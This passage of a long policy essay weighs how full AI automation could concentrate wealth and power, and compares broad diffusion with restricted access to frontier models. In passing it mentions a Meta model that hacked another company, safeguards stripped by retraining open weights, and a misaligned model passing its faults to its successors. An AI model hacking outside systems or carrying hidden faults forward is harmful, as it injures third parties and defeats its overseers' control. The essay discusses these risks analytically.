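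Trammell and Patel conclude that high taxes on capital would require an international agreement, which would be hard to enforce because a tax haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. But governments could tax more heavily without discouraging work, since nobody would need to work. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy if all income goes to the owners of capital. The economic case for redistribution is strong, provided that governments remain willing and able to carry it out.

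### People with no shares, countries with no AI

Small investments could become valuable. If returns rose to 30% a year, $10,000 in shares would grow to about $106,000 in nine years and then pay about $32,000 a year. But the owner would have to live on something else in the meantime, and many people have nothing to invest. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42% own no shares.

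Property is the main asset of many poorer families, but it may not help them much. A house in Kansas City can't be used to produce chips or robots. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people rather than from the land itself, since the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The fastest-growing AI companies are also often private, so most small investors can't buy shares in them.

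*Life after work* concedes that people without assets might live badly or even starve, but considers the risk "quite small" for citizens of rich democracies. Only about a sixth of the world's population lives in high-income countries. Full automation would remove the usual way for other countries to catch up, which is to bring in modern equipment and put their cheap labour to better use, as South Korea did. Trammell and Patel expect that if labour is worth almost nothing, countries' incomes will stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Selling minerals would do little to change this, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the mines.

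Foreign aid would have to grow enormously to fill the gap. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in 2024. Ten times that amount, divided among the 6.8 billion people who live elsewhere, would be about $300 a year each. Although those people would still benefit from cheaper medicines and free software and could keep trading with each other, they would have no vote in the countries that taxed the robots.

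### What Qatar shows

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, with AI in the role of the country's migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month.

Qatar shows that people can live very well on work done by others. It also shows that doing the work doesn't entitle anyone to the wealth, since migrants do nearly all the work and get few of the benefits. A person's share depends on citizenship, which the state controls. Full automation would help people in the same way only if a rich state counted them as members.

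Other oil states have treated their citizens very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led rulers who feared their people, as Oman's did, to buy them off with welfare.

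Norway shared its oil wealth without such a threat, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports Barnett's optimism about rich democracies more than his critics admit. It is still weak evidence about full automation, because oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, and the state depends on its people for most of the rest and for its teachers, soldiers and police.

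### Why governments have looked after people

Drago and Laine call it the "intelligence curse" when states and companies earn their money from AI and so lose their reason to invest in people. Today, a government that builds a school can expect more tax revenue when the pupils grow up, and a company that pays well gets better staff. Once machines do all the work, neither investment brings a return. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government has no financial reason to pay for them.

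They also think the curse could be worse than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces. If machines did those jobs and watched for unrest, rulers would have less to fear from a revolt like the one that helped the people of Oman.

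*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It distinguishes the influence people have on a state through deliberate acts, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ruins its people today loses revenue and risks a mutiny, even if it never holds an election. Nobody has seen how well voting works without the second kind of influence, because every state so far has needed people.

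People could lose influence without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry lets AI draft its rules to save time, and soon only AI can understand them. Companies that profit from automation lobby for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

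Welfare payments may not solve this problem. If citizens live on money from the state instead of paying taxes to it, the state has more power over them and is less accountable to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to help people. That timing makes sense, but a state funded by such a tax would be like an oil state, which doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, so citizens would need firm legal rights to the money.

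The argument is weaker on how far the loss of power would go. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states would have less reason to serve their citizens, but doubts that the leaders of governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI was misaligned. If those leaders kept their power, a few people would be in control rather than no one. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

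### Votes, property and the power of the rich

Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have less political power than people think. Research finds that campaign spending has only small effects on votes, and social programmes for the poor and middle class are usually the largest items in government budgets. They argue that the rich would have stopped redistribution long ago if they could.

This is good evidence about today's democracies, but the rich still need other people's work, and a general strike would cost them a great deal. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI nobody would notice. Much of the money for today's social programmes comes from taxes on pay, so the size of these programmes does not show that voters could make the owners of capital fund everything. Social spending also grew while governments increasingly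 depended on educated workers and mass armies, so its growth could be explained by that dependence or by the power of voters.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without workers' economic power. Voters may be more willing to tax inherited capital than wages, because they see it as less deserved. Power can also come from the ability to cause damage, and advanced technology may spread that ability widely. They give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. A state with enough AI might catch anyone who made such a threat, however. Trammell and Patel hope for a less dangerous way to give ordinary people a say, but they don't describe one.

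Property rights offer another kind of protection. A pensioner's shares pay dividends whether or not she is useful to anyone, and owners of large fortunes have a strong interest in courts that protect all property. But people without assets need the state to take a large part of what the owners earn. A rule against taking anyone's capital would protect small shareholders but make it harder to support people who have no capital. In his Epoch AI essay, Barnett warned that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI might then be bad for human welfare. Drago notes that *Life after work* leaves this warning out.

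Great wealth might make generosity so cheap that hardly anyone would object to it. Drago and Laine answer in a later chapter that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. They use the change from bronze to iron weapons as an example of how competition can change who has power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford weapons made from it ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

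Spending on citizens could slow a country's growth relative to its rivals. As a rough illustration, suppose that two countries start with economies of the same size, and that growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested. The first reinvests 60% and grows by 30% a year. The second spends 13% of output on its citizens, which leaves 47% to reinvest and gives growth of 23.5%. After ten years the second country's economy is 60% as large as the first's, and after thirty years it is 21% as large. A government that felt secure could accept this, but one that feared conquest might not. The race for a decisive lead could therefore make it harder to share the gains from automation.

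### The labour market in 2026

AI has not yet caused a general collapse in American pay, judging by tax receipts. The Congressional Budget Office reports that withheld taxes, which come mostly from pay, were 3% higher from October 2025 to April 2026 than a year earlier. Income and payroll taxes together were also higher over the nine months to June than a year before, according to The Fiscal Times.

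Tax receipts are a crude measure of how AI affects jobs. They are not adjusted for inflation, and they change when tax rules do. They could also keep growing if companies stopped hiring beginners in a few occupations while pay rose elsewhere, so some people may already be worse off even though the national total looks healthy.

Those figures are very weak evidence about full automation, because both optimists and pessimists expect wages to hold up at first. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes wages that rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Suppose each operation at a hospital requires ten tasks and machines learn to do nine of them. The hospital can then perform many more operations, but each still requires a person for the tenth task, so it bids up the pay of people who can do it. When a machine learns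 the tenth task, their pay falls to what the machine costs, even though wage statistics looked excellent a year earlier.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and would supply a much larger share as the intelligence curse took hold. In the United States, the corporate tax share has recently fallen, so the federal government still depends heavily on taxes from people with jobs. Workers can use that dependence to demand a legal claim on future AI income, but they may see little reason to while their wages are rising.

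## Broad diffusion as the alternative

People who fear a single winner, or a future in which most people have nothing to bargain with, often propose spreading AI as widely as possible. They can mean several things by this:

- Many developers at the frontier: several companies or countries can build models about as good as the best.
- Wide access to the strongest models: almost anyone can use them, through a company's servers or by downloading the weights.
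- Wide use across the economy: hospitals, farms and tax offices have reorganised their work around AI.

A country can have any of these without the others. If every American developer kept its best model for its own staff, the United States would have several frontier developers but no public access to the best models. A country with no AI industry can let its citizens subscribe to the best foreign models, but even if all of them did, its hospitals might still send records by fax. A government could also put a two-year-old model into every school and clinic, even if its country couldn't build one and had no access to the best models.

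Rival developers make it harder for one project to dominate, and public access lets outsiders find out what a model can do. Neither raises a country's income much until people use AI at work.

### Inventing first or using most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide use matters most. His book is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which transform most of the economy. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss his main cases:

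- Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many ordinary engineers, some of whom learned their trade at evening lectures, and they spread machinery through its industries.
- Germany had the star chemists of the late 19th century, but the United States rose further by using machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

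Ding concludes that a country needs a broad base of people who can apply a new technology. He thinks the United States is well placed to have one for AI, but that its officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China. Turning away Chinese students, for example, shrinks the supply of engineers.

If a technology takes 30 years to spread through a country's economy, a four-month lead in inventing it is about 1% of that time. A rival country that spread it in 25 years would more than make up for its late start.

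The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that we usually recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that few politicians will plan for results decades away. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the harder question of whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers and copying itself. In Ding's cases, factories had to wait for people to learn new skills. If the engineers are AIs that arrive already trained, diffusion might take three years instead of 30, and four months would be 11% of that time. The country with the best AI might then also be the fastest to spread it.

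Ding's history is also about economic leadership, not conquest. A government could become very dangerous by using AI in its cyber forces, weapons laboratories and robot factories, even if civilian institutions such as hospitals had barely adopted it. His history is a good reason not to race for economic growth, but it is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's fear of a military surprise. A country could also follow Ding's advice at home and still refuse to share its best models abroad.

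### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do. They also oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. They would rather build resilience, society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

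One of their reasons is that a model often lacks the information to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and only the person who asked for it knows which. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and safer browsers. They would control materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA to defend against biological weapons.

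They also think that restriction creates new dangers. If thousands of services depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Only the few companies that own the models can study them closely. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restriction fails at once, and society may have neglected its other defences.

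In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restriction gains a few months at most. They see no physical bottleneck for AI like the enriched uranium that nuclear bomb makers need. They overlook the huge computing clusters that training requires, but the four-month lag of open-weight models supports their estimate. They add that free programs have for years been far better than any unaided person at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems.

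The weak point of broad diffusion is speed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that defenders often have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI, while attackers don't. A hospital might take years to install protection that a criminal could start testing immediately. They also admit that governments have been bad at building resilience. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

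Some of their proposals, including publishing model weights, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this and recommend proceeding cautiously while being ready to change course. But nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also disputes their forecast, arguing that a gradual start doesn't show AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. It still accepts that their policies may be right, because defenders must not slow down while adversaries speed up.

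### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues that spreading AI without building defences would not even prevent tyranny, because where attacking is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers them protection and then rules them permanently.

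As an example of decentralised defence, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Cheap testers detect it in the air, filters remove much of it, and most people wear a mask or stay at home when they get a warning. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If filters halve that number, and 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

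Such defences take time to build. Buterin found one reply from AI safety researchers especially compelling: AGI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's chips.

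This device is surprisingly centralised for an advocate of decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. That power is less dangerous than the power to choose whose AI runs. A bigger difficulty is that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, a point Buterin makes about regulation in general. If military chips had no off switch, a pause would leave armies with most of the working AI.

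### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, puts more trust in wide access itself. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people want incompatible things. He would rely on a balance of power instead. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects the same pattern in business and computer security. He thinks the greatest danger is that leading companies will train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

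The comparison with lawyers works because a trial gives both sides a chance to answer and a judge decides. But a terrorist with a virus chooses when to release it, and a vaccine then has to reach billions of people. Zuckerberg notes that such attacks have been rare. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and would change strategy if harmful examples appeared. If the first example were a pandemic, that change would come too late for millions of people.

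Equal access to a model also does not give people equal power. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies. Zuckerberg relies on this advantage, since he expects the police and the army to have more computing power than criminals. But the same advantage would favour governments and large companies over ordinary people.

He sees a similar problem with AI that improves itself. If such a system became 100 times as efficient, then with 1% of the world's computing power it could outdo everyone else combined. He proposes that companies such as Meta build enough data centres to keep up, while using most of their capacity for people's own goals. This would work only if the efficiency gains spread quickly, because a company without them would need 100 times as many chips to keep up.

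Meta has a commercial interest in broad diffusion. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts the company's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter, and an assistant that knows a person's goals could be very useful to advertisers, though Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't read. Meta has also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and a company that is behind loses less by publishing its models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

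Zuckerberg's position has changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, 2025). A year later Meta announced it was publishing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Anyone who downloads those weights can run them without Meta's permission. Meta's free assistant will also give people wide access, but Meta will run the servers and set the rules.

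Zuckerberg also sets limits on giving AI to "everyone." He wants people all over the world to use American AI without every country being able to build its own, and he supports controls on chip exports because they slow foreign developers.

### Whether defence can keep up

The most serious objection to wide access is that it spreads the means of mass harm. Suppose that one user in a million would attempt a mass killing with an AI's help, and that one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Ten thousand vetted users would probably make no attempts, while a billion users would make about 1,000, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. To cut that chance to 1%, defences would have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is, in effect, that defences against some technology will fall short of this.

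Publishing the weights adds to the danger, because the developer can no longer ban a dangerous user, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Software security is a limited test of whether defence can keep up, because AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count for the whole of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the high volume to searches with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

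If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady at 1.4%, the number exploited still rises with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. The flaws that AI finds do not seem unusually attractive to attackers. By July 2026 attackers had exploited only about 1% of them, and a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

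Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic has used its Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed and another 4,866 reported but not fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers fixed about 22 flaws a month between the two counts, and at that rate the rest would take 18 years.

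The backlog is probably less alarming than it looks, because many reports are wrong or repeat others. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixed flaws. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, five reported flaws turned out to be one. Anthropic lowered several totals in November after finding duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But sorting good reports from bad ones takes work, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Users also have to install a fix before it protects them.

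Organisations with paid security staff did much better. Devtake reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic writes that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. So defence can keep pace where somebody pays for repairs. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and many schools and hospitals have nobody to do the work.

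Anthropic restricted access to Mythos while defenders were using it, so even a better record would not show that it is safe to give everyone the strongest models. Biological attacks are also harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A company can send out a software patch within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to eight billion people takes far longer.

### Open and restricted models in late 2026

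Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to hand-picked organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Hacker News (2026), it expected models of similar ability to become broadly available soon and urged software developers to release fixes faster. In November it released two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

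Access to the strongest models may become narrower still. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Internal use would protect the public from misuse by outsiders, but it would give insiders an exclusive advantage that could help them seize power. Anthropic told Axios that it would not make a misaligned model safe either. A model that does the company's research could pass its faults on to the next model even if it is never released.

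Chinese developers have published stronger models than American developers have. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. An open developer can therefore make a model somewhat less dangerous, but in this case general progress raised the score several times more than the precaution lowered it.

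This openness may not last. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same month without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg. But as long as some capable developer publishes its weights, restrictions by American companies only delay wide access.

### Options between open and closed

Several proposals would spread some of the benefits or control of AI without giving everyone the strongest models. The table compares them with publishing everything and with releasing nothing.

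| Option | Risks it reduces | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the best weights | One company or government controlling everyone's AI | Mass harm by small groups; no way to withdraw a model |
| Keep the best models internal | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by insiders; faults that outsiders can't find |
| Staged access, with defenders first | Attackers getting a new capability before defences are ready | Favouritism, and a temporary monopoly for the chosen users |
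| Merge national projects into a multinational one | Racing and war between the members | Leaks, slow decisions and a single project to seize |
| Smaller powers build a joint project | Dependence on the United States and China | One more competitor in the race, and one more target for thieves |
| Share benefits but not weights | Misuse, and poverty in countries without AI | Dependence on a supplier that can cut off access |

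Staged access can last only until others catch up. If that takes six months, roughly the current lag in hacking ability, the repair rate in Anthropic's list would allow only about 130 more fixes. A head start therefore helps little unless somebody also pays for repairs. Zuckerberg suggests starting earlier, by giving the government partly trained versions of each model so it can strengthen important systems before the public release. This would give defenders more time without making anyone else wait. It would also give the government early access to the best hacking tools, which it could use against its critics.

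A multinational project can reduce or increase the number of developers. If the United States and China merged their projects, neither would have to fear that the other was ahead in the shared work, though both might keep a secret programme as insurance. They would also have to agree where to put the computers, because the host country could seize them. They could spread the data centres over several countries so that no host had enough chips to train the strongest model alone. If Japan, France and Brazil built a joint model, they would gain bargaining power with American and Chinese suppliers, but they would also add a competitor, which usually increases the pressure to cut corners on safety.

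Voting is another difficulty. Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave votes in proportion to investment, and the United States began with about 61%. A similar rule for AI would attract the country with the most chips but give the others little protection from that country. Blockchain News' *Vitalik Buterin's Vision of Techno-Optimism and AI's Future* reports that Buterin has weighed a multinational consortium against a world of many competing AIs. He leaned towards linking people more closely with AI, for example through brain implants, so that they could keep up with it.

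Aschenbrenner's plan includes sharing benefits without sharing weights, but he would make the offer to China only once an American victory was certain. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who hope for such a settlement are generally not confident that democracies will win. An earlier offer could do more good by weakening the motive to race, as in Tan's model.

It also matters what the leader shares. If it publishes the formula for a malaria vaccine, no later government can take the formula back, whereas a subscription to an AI doctor can end overnight. Leaders may prefer subscriptions because they can threaten to withdraw them from a country that breaks safety rules. One compromise would be to give each country a subscription to the best model, along with the weights of an older one that is no more dangerous than models already publicly available. If the supplier ended the subscription,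 the country's clinics and schools could keep using the older model.
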